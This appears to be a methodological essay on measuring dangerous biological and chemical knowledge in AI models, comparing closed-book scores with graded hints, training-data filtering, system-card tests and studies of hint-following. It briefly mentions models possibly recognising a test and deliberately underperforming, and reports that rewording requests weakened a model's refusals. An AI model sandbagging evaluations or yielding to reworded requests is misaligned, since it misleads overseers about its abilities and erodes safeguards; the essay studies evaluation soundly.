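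The largest gain in the study is probably misleading. Qwen3 Coder Plus rose by 66 points, but its closed-book score was below the 25% expected from blind guessing, and the researchers could count only 187 of its 217 answers. The model may have failed to answer in the required format until it was given the longer prompt. Another Qwen coding model, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, scored 21%, while a version adapted for materials science scored 84%, so the 21% score also looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of knowledge. A spurious 66-point gain would inflate the average for a group of 20 to 27 models by two or three points.

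The score of LLaMAT-2-chat, a model specialised in materials science, instead fell to 16%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Vosoughi and colleagues think specialised training left the model unable to absorb familiar concepts in unfamiliar wording. That could explain a fall towards 25%, but the lower score suggests that the model had also stopped giving usable answers.

All twelve models that scored above 90% without a passage did worse with a revised one, by between 0.9 and 5.8 points. They include GPT-4.5, which had drafted the passages. The researchers attribute these losses to interference, meaning that redundant text distracts a model from what it already knows. They give an example from a weaker model, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, on a question about why atoms scatter X-rays less strongly at wider angles. Without a passage, the model correctly chose interference within the electron cloud. The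 passage gave that explanation but added that thermal vibration can also weaken the signal, and the model switched to thermal vibration.

Interference may not fully explain the lower scores. The twelve models answered the same questions with the same passages, so a handful of misleading passages or wrong answer keys could have lowered all their scores together. GPT-5's score fell by only eight questions. For at least one calculation, in which scattered waves cancel out, the paper gives the correct result as *f* in one place and zero in another. Its formula, *F* = *f*[1 + e^(iπ(*h*+*k*))], gives *f*(1 − 1) = 0 when *h* + *k* is odd. If the answer key has *f*, a model that understood an accurate passage and calculated correctly would be marked wrong.

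The effect of a passage also depended on how much the model could write. When the researchers limited o3-mini to 256 tokens of output, passages raised its score from 77.4% to 80.7%. With a limit of 2,560 tokens, the same passages lowered its score from 95.4% to about 90%. Evaluators should therefore allow plenty of output and keep the limit the same at every hint level.

OPENXRD supports the basic idea behind graded hints, since many models that lacked some crystallography knowledge could use it when a passage supplied it. Like the invented model A, GPT-5 had little room to improve, because it missed only seven questions without a passage.

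### Removing knowledge from training and supplying it later

When a model scores higher with a document than without it, evaluators usually infer that the model lacked the information and could use it. They can rarely check this, because they don't know what the training data contained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, avoided this problem by training their own models and removing the information from the training data.

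The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. Another language model had compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, and the stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only 5.0% there. All the models trained on the same total amount of text, so a difference in their scores should come from the content of that text, not the amount.

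The researchers measured closed-book knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, with questions chosen to be fairly harmless in themselves. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, only a little below the 50% at which they stopped training the unfiltered model. They therefore used two reduced versions. One kept 868 questions that at least one of three other models failed to guess from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions, and for each the researchers showed the model every option separately and recorded the answer to which it assigned the highest probability.

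The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version and worse than the unfiltered model on the first. Their scores on general knowledge and common-sense tests did not appear to decline.

For the open-book test, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstracts. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to read a technical passage on the subject and extract information from it.

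This is good evidence that a model can fail a closed-book test purely because it lacks information. A developer that filtered its training data and reported only closed-book scores would mislead readers about what the model could do for someone with the right papers.

But the experiment required comprehension at most, because the abstract contained the answer and so worked like a level-3 hint. Model C, the hypothetical model that needed a nearly complete solution, would probably have passed too. To test whether a filtered model can reason about a subject it never studied, researchers would have to supply the facts separately and ask a question that requires combining them. The models were also small by current standards and had no training in following instructions. Larger ones might do more with the same documents.

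Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards in the study, also makes open-book scores harder to interpret. It is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with this training did badly on the open-book questions even though they were given the answer. An evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that the models couldn't understand biology, when the safeguard was interfering. As with refusals, the remedy is to test a version without the safeguard.

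O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. This is convincing when one page contains the answer, but less so when the user would have to recognise which of fifty papers matters or combine facts from several.

### The attacker who already has the protocol

Open-book access also raises a question about closed-book tests that developers already use. ProtocolQA, a question set from LAB-Bench (the 2024 predecessor of LABBench2), tests whether models can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI has used an open-answer version.

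In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that planted errors resemble the ones that occur in real laboratories. They also point out that a real attacker could look up the correct public protocol, which makes it unclear what the test measures. They consider SecureBio's virology test more informative because it targets tacit knowledge and its questions are meant to have no answer online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, so looking things up evidently did not help them much.

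The objection about the public protocol is right about the task as written. In an invented example from baking, a bread recipe calls for 200 grams of salt instead of 10, and the dough doesn't rise. A baker who has the original recipe can find the mistake by comparing the two, without knowing what salt does to yeast. A model that finds the mistake without the original shows some knowledge of baking, but its answer gives the baker nothing they couldn't get from the original recipe.

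The best reply is that a correct protocol doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. Suppose the baker follows the correct recipe exactly, but in a mountain town, where lower air pressure makes dough rise faster, and the loaf collapses. Comparing recipes won't help, because the text contains no error. The baker needs someone who can work out from the collapsed loaf what went wrong and adjust the method. On this view, a planted error is a convenient stand-in for the many things that can go wrong in the lab, and ProtocolQA measures the ability to connect a bad result with its cause.

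Some evidence suggests that models need much more than a published protocol to adapt it to a specific experiment. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments on Benchling, a laboratory software platform, and turned the differences into 149 tasks, each with a rubric. Every model got the published protocol and internet access. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even with the best of ten attempts counted for each task, the top model missed about a quarter of the credit. Models did comparatively badly on tasks that depended on intuition about what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach.

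The 59% score could be better or worse than a working scientist's, because Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks, counted refusals and badly formatted answers as zero, and did not test human experts. They also had no closed-book condition, which would have shown how much the protocol helped. Most of the tasks involve adapting or checking a procedure for a new purpose, and fewer than a fifth are classed mainly as troubleshooting. The results show that having the protocol doesn't guarantee success. ProtocolQA's defenders also need evidence that a model good at spotting planted errors is good at the work that remains, which these results don't provide.

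ProtocolQA2, a revised test in LABBench2, addresses part of the objection. Its 125 tasks use longer protocols, some unpublished, so an attacker would have no public original to consult for those. But the errors are still artificial. The writers had to choose changes that would cause an unambiguous failure, and the model has to name a single important mistake, whereas a real experiment may fail for several minor reasons at once.

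Running ProtocolQA as an open-book test, with the correct protocol attached, would answer this more directly. Scores would probably approach 100%, which would confirm that a person with the public document has little need for the model on this task. The evaluator could then keep the correct protocol attached, change the conditions as in the mountain bakery, and ask why the procedure failed. A model that still succeeds provides something the document doesn't contain.

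## What published biological and chemical evaluations have done

None of the biological tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 or SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 uses a full series of graded hints. Most give the model one fixed amount of information, often a set of laboratory measurements. Only two, both Anthropic's, test a model on the same task with different kinds or amounts of help. In a few others, the model gets more information as it proceeds, but the question also changes, so the results don't form a hint curve.

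| How the information varies | Tests |
|---|---|
| Same task under several conditions | Anthropic's virus-shell test |
| Same task at two levels | Anthropic's RNA test |
| More information at each stage, but a new question | OpenAI's bacterial evolution test; SecureBio's informal test with an unpublished study |
| One fixed amount | OpenAI's virus-shell test, protein-function test and Bio-Probe; SecureBio's ReproBAIT |
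| Too little detail to tell what the model had | OpenAI's cell-entry test and its four tests for the High level |

Chemical weapons get much less attention than biological ones. OpenAI also treats its biological results as indicators for chemistry, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. All of Anthropic's automated tests in this area are biological, and for chemistry it relies on the judgment of a few experts.

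### Laboratory data instead of hints

OpenAI's tests for its Critical level, which concerns new threats, measure how well a model can predict or design biological molecules. The company had three such tests but is retiring two after finding problems with both.

In one retired test, the model had to identify which of five similar proteins binds to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model how many would bind, though the answer was always one. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

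The label was accidentally a strong hint. Suppose a model earns credit only for naming exactly the right set. Knowing that exactly one of the five candidates binds, rather than at least one, cuts the possible answers from 31 to five. The label would then supply log₂(31/5), or about 2.6 bits, and raise the success rate of blind guessing from 3% to 20%. The Astra version that OpenAI reports scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Critical mark of 30%. Picking one candidate at random would have done better than either model, so Astra may usually have named several candidates or none. If so, its score is weak evidence about its knowledge of proteins.

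In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences in competition with a free design tool. Astra won 11% of the time, far below the 90% mark. Another AI model judged the designs by predicting how well each would work, and OpenAI worried that later models might raise their scores by reproducing the judge's mistakes.

The three replacements use unpublished measurements from scientific collaborators, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Together with the test that OpenAI kept, they produced these results:

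| Test | What the model gets | Astra's best score | Critical mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shells (kept) | 5,000 measured variants of a virus used in gene therapy, analysis software and web search | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | Measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry | Not fully disclosed | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Bacterial evolution | Genetic data up to the current day, and analysis software | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

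Astra missed all four marks, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. The marks are rough, so the size of a shortfall is a poor guide to how far a model is from being dangerous. OpenAI set the marks for the three new tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. Astra's scores were close to Sol's on virus shells (where Sol scored 0.529) and cell entry (0.43), and its clearest gain was on protein function, where Sol scored 0.30.

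Measurements help a model differently from the facts in a level-2 hint. In the invented flight question, the measurements would be a list of departure and arrival times for 200 other flights. A model could infer the time difference from the list without knowing anything about time zones. It could likewise predict virus shells by fitting a statistical pattern to the 5,000 examples, with little recall of biology or reasoning about it. OpenAI reports only the result with all 5,000 examples, but it could find out how much they contribute by repeating the test with none and with 500.

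The protein-function test limits the benefit of recall. The protein is well studied, so the training data may include published results for some variants. OpenAI put those variants in the half that it shows the model and tested the model on the less familiar ones. Remembering the published results therefore gives the model little direct advantage, because it has already been shown those values.

The bacterial evolution test comes closest to a series of hints. It uses data from a 30-day experiment in which viruses that infect bacteria evolved alongside plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. On day 1, the model gets that day's genetic data and predicts which mutations will appear later. On day 2, it gets two days of data, and so on. But the mutations it has to predict change as the days pass, and later ones may be easier or harder to predict regardless of the added data. OpenAI also reports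 one overall score instead of a score for each day.

The same data could produce a hint curve if the target stayed fixed. For example, OpenAI could give the model 1, 5, 10 or 20 days of data and ask which mutations first appear after day 20. Asking only about mutations that first appear after day 20 would keep the answers out of the data.

The score for this test is a negative log-likelihood, which falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the mutations that actually occurred. Astra scored 12.58, and the mark is 9.40. If OpenAI averaged the score over mutations and used natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra typically gave those mutations about 1/24 of the probability needed to reach the mark (e^3.18 ≈ 24).

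### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

The same four tests appear in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a version of Astra for approved biology laboratories. OpenAI released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again rates the model High in biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, describes small net progress on the Critical-level tests and a slight fall on the High-level ones. He also worries that models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. If a model did this at only some hint levels, its hint curve would change in shape as well as height.

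OpenAI also introduced an exploratory test called Bio-Probe (description quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly, from experiments they ran in 2025 or 2026. The model gets some experimental context and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

A model can't recall an unpublished result, but it can guess. Researchers often test hypotheses they already think are true, so a model that gave every hypothesis an 80% chance of being true might look well informed. The evaluator should compare the model with that simple strategy. Twenty-one results are also a very small sample. If a model predicted 15 correctly (71%), the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way.

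In the version OpenAI describes, the model always gets the context. Withholding it would add a second hint level. If the model did just as well without the context, it would be judging how plausible the hypothesis sounds and ignoring the experiment.

Scale AI's *SciPredict* makes this kind of comparison for harmless experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts separate each experiment's set-up from its outcome and write down background knowledge that would help someone deduce the outcome. Evaluators can test a model with and without that knowledge, which is close to comparing level 2 with level 0. The questions come from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, so older models were not trained on those papers, but newer models may well have been.

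Two levels can show that information helps, but a third level, with a nearly complete solution, is needed to tell whether a model that still fails has trouble with the facts or only with the format.

### The same task under different conditions

Anthropic's virus-shell test is the best published example of varying the help a model gets while keeping the task the same. The model estimates the probability that each of 1,000 unpublished variants will assemble into a working shell. Anthropic gives it no measured examples or internet access, and runs the test under five conditions.

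In the first condition, the model has only its own knowledge and standard software. In the second, it also gets ESM-2, a public AI model trained on protein sequences. In the other three, it has to train a model like ESM-2 itself, using sequences from a related virus strain, a general protein database or both. Anthropic runs each condition eight times. The variants, the 24-hour limit, the graphics processor and the two-million-token limit stay the same, so a difference between conditions should come from the extra resource or from chance.

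These conditions still don't form a series of increasing help, like one that runs from a list of facts to a nearly complete solution. A protein database provides a different kind of help from ESM-2, and using it takes skill in machine learning as well as biology.

Anthropic treats a model as notably capable if it beats a simple use of ESM-2 in the first condition, which Mythos 5.1 did. Anthropic calls this condition "reasoning only", but also expects the model to draw on published research about virus shells. The condition is level 0 on the graded-hint scale, so it doesn't separate recall from reasoning.

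Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in the two conditions that included sequences from the related strain. These sequences could mislead a model that took them at face value, so the conditions resemble the wrong-hint control. Anthropic examined the models' work and found that both reached similar conclusions about which strain the sequences came from but corrected for the difference in different ways. It did not treat the lower score as a loss of dangerous ability. That seems reasonable, though a version with sequences from the correct strain would show how much the mismatch lowers each model's score.

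OpenAI and Anthropic both got their virus-shell tests from Dyno Therapeutics, but the two results can't establish which model is better at the task. Astra fell short of OpenAI's passing score, and Mythos 5.1 reached Anthropic's. However, Astra had 5,000 measured examples and web search, while Mythos 5.1 had neither. OpenAI's passing score of 0.600 is about twice the 0.288 that a simple use of ESM-2 scores on its version of the test. Astra's 0.528 would have met a passing score like Anthropic's, although with much more help than Mythos 5.1 had.

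Anthropic's RNA test gives the model RNA sequences with numerical scores but deliberately doesn't explain what the scores measure. The model has to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that would score highly. Facts about a particular molecule are of little use when the model doesn't know which molecule it has, so the test mostly measures how well the model finds patterns in unfamiliar data.

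Since 2018, Dyno has given the same problem to 57 specialists who combine biology with machine learning. On average, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of these specialists in design and above the 90th in prediction. One of its eight runs outperformed all 57 at prediction.

Anthropic then repeated the task and added eight reports, each with a score, that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had written about its own attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Earlier models had improved on all but one, where the reports made little difference or made results worse.

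But the limits also rose, from two hours of tool use and one million tokens to 24 hours and two million tokens, and some or all of the improvement may have come from that. A third condition with the higher limits and no reports would show how much. The reports might also give away answers. If they list the sequences that the earlier model designed, a new model could start from the best one without understanding why it worked.

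SecureBio's agent tasks also provide help, but in fixed amounts. On ReproBAIT, the agent has to rebuild a biological AI tool described in published papers, which it is given. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of the model without safeguards reached between 78% and 107% of the tools' published performance, depending on the task. ReproBAIT has no closed-book condition, so it is unclear how much the papers helped. Another set of tasks, ABLE, divides a protein design workflow into one planning task and eight practical ones, some of which start from prepared material. This division reveals much of the plan, as the subtasks did in the hacking tests. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused the highest-level planning steps but still had the best results on every task it attempted.

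### Did the model have enough time and tokens?

Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card worried that the model had too few resources on the ordinary RNA task. A million tokens cost $50 at the price of Claude Fable 5.1, a related model, while the specialists who took the test had two to three hours and could earn the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, but their prices imply six to fifteen times, before counting the cost of the graphics processor.

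Cost may not be the right comparison. A model reads and writes code much faster than a person, so two hours of tool use could be generous even if a million tokens is not. The reviewers want Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changes as the limit rises, which would avoid having to choose a comparison. If the score levels off well below one million tokens, the limit doesn't matter.

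Hinted tests need the same check. A model that runs out of tokens at level 2 will look unable to combine facts when it may have been partway through doing so. Longer hints also use more tokens, so a fixed limit leaves fewer for reasoning at the higher levels.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. Their main criticism was that this conclusion depends heavily on expert opinion, perhaps from fewer than ten people, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities. They also noted that Anthropic had added no automated test for this threshold since May.

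### Experts who supply the hints

Expert red-teaming also involves hints, though usually no one counts them. An expert who asks a precise question tells the model which problem matters and which approaches are worth considering. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tends to develop whatever framing the user gives it, so weak questions get weak answers. A group of Anthropic's science fellows reported needing their expertise to ask questions that produced useful information.

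This makes the experts' ratings hard to interpret. The biologists' median rating for how much Mythos 5.1 would help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The third chemist may have had a harder problem or higher standards, or may have given the model less information in the questions. Three ratings are too few to tell which explanation is right, and they would be easier to interpret if Anthropic reported how much each expert had told the model.

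The experts agreed more about the model's ideas. It reliably recombined and extended published knowledge, but it rarely proposed anything they considered new, and it tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for keeping the model below CB-2. The result is a little like the flat middle of Model C's curve, since more help from the user didn't produce better ideas. However, the prompts weren't graded, and the experts mostly used an earlier version without safety training. Anthropic suspects that version was somewhat weaker in this respect.

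OpenAI tried the opposite approach with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the card, as quoted by Turner, two leading experts in pandemic science used minimal, open-ended prompts to see what sensitive information a version without safeguards would offer. They imitated an adversary who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for dangerous ideas. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons but published the experts' conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

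Minimal prompts keep the help close to level 0. That suits the adversary OpenAI had in mind, so the result is mildly reassuring about that threat. The experts' diagnosis is less secure, because models B and C in the invented example had the same score at level 0 even though only C struggled to combine facts. An expert could have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra resembles B or C by naming the relevant concepts in the prompt. The experts may have had other reasons for their diagnosis, ones that OpenAI can't publish.

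SecureBio came closer to varying how much help the model received when it assessed GPT-5.5. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking to two pre-release versions. In one conversation, they told the model the aim of a study and which samples were available, then asked it to propose experiments. Its proposals largely matched those in an unpublished follow-up study. They then showed it two figures from that study, which it interpreted correctly and more fully than GPT-5.4 did with the same context.

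The study was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have remembered it. But the match may be less impressive than it sounds, because a good scientist might propose much the same experiments from the same aim and samples. SecureBio does not report testing this with scientists. In the second stage, the model had to interpret figures, which is a separate skill from planning an experiment, so the figures weren't a hint for the first task. An evaluator could create a series of graded hints from a harmless unpublished study by asking for the main finding each time, first giving only the aim, then adding the methods and finally some of the data.

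In the same conversations, SecureBio found that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals. Hints also change a question's wording, so in a misuse test, accuracy could rise because the model has become more willing to answer, or fall because the hint makes the danger more obvious. Evaluators should report both accuracy and the refusal rate at every hint level.

### Search access and other missing details

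World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, shows how an undisclosed difference in information can affect a published score. It has 96 open-ended questions about biology that only a handful of experts know, and its rubrics list both points to include and errors to avoid. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, higher than any human expert who answered more than two questions.

Astra's card originally listed Astra at 61.6% on this test, compared with 67.6% for Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's score to 59.2% on 30 October, which widened its deficit to Sol from 6 points to 8.4. Astra had used web search for the original score, and the models in the comparison had not.

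If nothing else changed between the two runs, search raised the score by only 2.4 points, or about two questions out of 96. This small gain fits SecureBio's aim of asking about knowledge that is hard to find. It might also mean that Astra could already recall most of what it could have looked up.

SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored even lower on World Class Bio, while its virology score rose by about three points to 61%. The model did equally well on a revised virology test that SecureBio designed to resist shortcuts, which is some evidence that it wasn't relying on flaws in the questions. World Class Bio scores may have fallen because the newer models remember fewer rare facts, or because they know the facts but leave out points that the graders want. Giving the models the missing facts and asking again would help distinguish these explanations.

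Even the score for one model can vary between reports. In its report on Sol, SecureBio gives Sol 68% on World Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies about 59% for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio gave the pre-release version 53.2%. The difference of about six points may be due to changes in the model or in how SecureBio ran it, and is more than twice the apparent effect of search on Astra's score.

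Safety training can have a larger effect. GPT-Rosalind-6 uses the same weights as Astra but refuses less. Infobae reports that it answered 78.3% of questions correctly on a test of tacit knowledge about biological threats, compared with 63.3% for Astra. If one model had produced those scores at two hint levels, the 15-point rise would have looked like a strong effect of the information in the hints.

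The Astra card omits details needed to determine how much information the model had. OpenAI mentions web search when describing the virus-shell test but does not say, in its descriptions of the four High-level tests, whether Astra could search. This matters most for the questions about faulty published protocols, since the correct originals may be online. For the cell-entry test, OpenAI does not say what share of the measurements it withheld or whether the model saw the rest. The score of 0.45 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had, for example, half the data to learn from or none.

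The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues already covers documentation of how developers change and grade their tests. A developer that uses graded hints should also state how many levels there are, what kind of information each adds, whether the model could search, and how much time and how many tokens it had at each level. The developer can publish all of this even when the hints have to stay secret.

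## Whether rising scores separate recall from reasoning

Even a fully documented hint curve shows only how often a model was right at each level. To conclude anything about reasoning from it, an evaluator has to rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The hint supplies facts and not the answer.
2. A model that can reason but lacks those facts will succeed once it has them.
3. A model that can't reason will still fail.
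4. Nothing else that affects the score changes between levels.

If all four premises hold, a model that fails without the facts and succeeds with them can reason, and a model that still fails can't. The first conclusion needs premises 1, 3 and 4, while the second needs only 2 and 4. A test with leaky hints will therefore overrate some models, but the leaks don't undermine the conclusion that a model that still fails can't reason.

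### Hints that give away the answer or bring it back

If a hint points to the answer, a model can answer correctly without combining any facts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) measured how readily commercial models follow such hints. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was right, the models scored 99% or 100%. When it was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

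In another part of the study, the models answered 86% to 92% of the same questions correctly without hints, so they must often have abandoned an answer they could have given themselves. The wrong-hint control has the same weakness. The models' explanations were little help in detecting the effect, because ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases where it was wrong.

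A hint that states the correct option is close to an instruction, which developers train models to follow. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) used a weaker hint: "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". They tested three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, each on 800 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. For each question, they picked one option for the hint to suggest, whether or not it was correct. They ran each question 500 times per condition (200 for SmolLM3) to measure how often the model chose that option with and without the hint.

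The professor had the most influence, while the friend and the dog had nearly equal influence. In one run, Qwen wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition." For Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested option by at least 2 on average, enough to raise an option's probability from 25% to about 71%.

Guo and colleagues also told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its choice should make no difference. Both models moved towards its choice anyway, even when told that the source was never right. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift in log-odds by 5.89. It increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds of the hinted option by about 0.44,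 enough to take its probability from 25% to 34%.

These models have only two to four billion parameters, and larger ones may be less influenced by hints. The medical study suggests that larger models can still be influenced, although its hints were blunter. Both studies used hints that name an option, which a good level-2 hint never does, so they show what happens when premise 1 fails completely. A model that only copies the hinted option would score close to 100% with correct hints, and its normalised gain would be close to 1, higher than that of the hypothetical model B, which combines facts.

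The best fix is to make sure that copying from the hint can't raise the score. The control that gives the hint without the question can detect a leak, and open answers remove the options that a hint could point to or rule out. On a four-option question, a hint that eliminates two wrong options raises the accuracy of blind guessing from 25% to 50%. Guo and colleagues found that answers to some questions are much easier to sway than others, largely regardless of who gives the hint. Across questions, the shifts caused by a hint from a dog and a hint from a friend had correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Evaluators who have to use multiple choice could therefore first measure how far a bare opinion moves each answer, then give less weight to gains on the questions where answers move most.

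A hint can also prompt a model to recall something it has stored. Suppose a question asks which planet has completed exactly one orbit of the Sun since astronomers discovered it. The level-2 hint gives the discovery dates of Uranus (1781) and Neptune (1846) and the lengths of their orbits (84 and 165 years). A model could work out from these figures that the answer is Neptune. But newspapers reported in 2011 that Neptune had completed its first orbit since its discovery, and the date 1846 might be enough for the model to recall such a report. The score would then rise at level 2 because of recall, even though the hint had passed every check for leakage.

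Swapping the two orbital periods in the hint would expose recall, if the question says to treat the figures as true. Uranus would then have completed one orbit since its discovery and Neptune two. A model that answers "Uranus" has probably used the figures, while one that still answers "Neptune" has probably recalled the answer. With only two planets to choose from, a model could guess correctly, so the evaluator would need many such questions.

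Premise 3 can fail less obviously when the hint does the difficult part of the reasoning. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes AI agents that could restore a system's behaviour in an artificial experiment without finding out what had gone wrong. The agents could interpret isolated evidence, and could find the decisive observation in a full experimental record once they knew what to expect from each possible cause, but they couldn't work that out themselves.

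A list of predictions looks like a list of facts, so an evaluator might well put it at level 2. These agents would then succeed and produce a curve like B's, although the hint contained the result of the step they couldn't do. An evaluator can fix this by giving the predictions their own level, above the facts they follow from. A model that fails with the facts but succeeds with the predictions has trouble deriving the predictions from the facts, which is more useful to know than that it "can't reason".

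### Facts that the model gets but doesn't use

Premise 2 fails if a model that can reason gets the facts and still answers wrongly. *FinEval-KR* (2025), a test of financial problem-solving, adds and removes key knowledge in stages, much like a series of hints. Removing the knowledge lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 28%. With all the knowledge in the prompt, GPT-4o still got about 7.5% of the problems wrong. Missing knowledge seems to explain most of its failures on this test, and the remaining errors could be due to weak reasoning, careless slips or faulty answer keys.

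Models do worse when the facts contradict what they learned in training. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) checked whether models' written reasoning included each fact they needed. In 7.9% to 14.6% of outcomes, a model missed a fact without having missed an earlier one. In another 7.6% to 32.2%, it missed a fact after an earlier miss. Some models included every fact and still reached the wrong answer. Ordinary level-2 hints should cause fewer of these problems because they are true, but the swapped planets could cause them. A model that still answers "Neptune" may be able to reason well but not accept the false figures.

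The dog experiments include a small example of the same difficulty. If a source that is always wrong says the answer is C, then the answer isn't C. Qwen and Gemma failed to draw that conclusion and moved towards C. When the hint was instead "the answer is not (C)", both models moved away from C, by 3.1 and 1.5 on the log-odds scale. This resembles model C's curve, with failure on the separate facts and success once the hint has combined them. However, a strong tendency to choose whichever option the hint mentions as someone's answer could also explain it.

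Long hints can also distract a model, as the passages may have done to the strongest models on the crystallography questions. The irrelevant-text control and a simple reading question can help detect this.

Repeated attempts help distinguish a model that can't combine the facts from one that does so unreliably. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) classifies failures as an execution bottleneck if at least one of several attempts succeeds, meaning that the model can reach the answer but not dependably. If none succeeds, the paper assumes a knowledge bottleneck, meaning that further thinking alone is unlikely to help. At level 2 the model already has the facts, so failure on every attempt there would instead suggest that it can't combine them.

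Counting a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds works badly for multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses blindly among four options has a 94% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The result also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. It is better to use open-ended questions, fix the number of attempts in advance and report how many succeeded.

Another option is to have a language model diagnose each failure. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) gives a judge model a wrong answer and a correct one from a model that reasons more, then has it classify the cause of the error as reasoning, knowledge, both or unclear. This is inexpensive, but the judge's diagnosis is based only on the written answers. If models often leave a decisive hint out of their explanations, as in the medical study, they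 may also leave out other causes. The method applies only to wrong answers, so it can't show whether a correct answer came from memory.

### Refusals that change with the hint

Premise 4 fails if a hint makes the model more or less willing to answer. The effect on the curve then depends on how the evaluator counts refusals.

OpenAI's upper bound counts them as successes, which is sensible for judging whether a model might have crossed a danger threshold. It is much less suitable for comparing hint levels, as an invented example shows. Two models each get 100 questions.

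| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D, level 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Model D, level 1 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Model D, level 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model E, level 0 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Model E, level 2 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | 90% | 75% |

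Hints make D more willing to answer. It gets three times as many questions right at level 2 as at level 0, but under OpenAI's method its curve is flat at first and then falls. An evaluator who saw only that curve would conclude that the facts were useless to D or even confused it. Hints make E more cautious. Its curve rises by 40 points under OpenAI's method but falls by 10 if refusals count as wrong.

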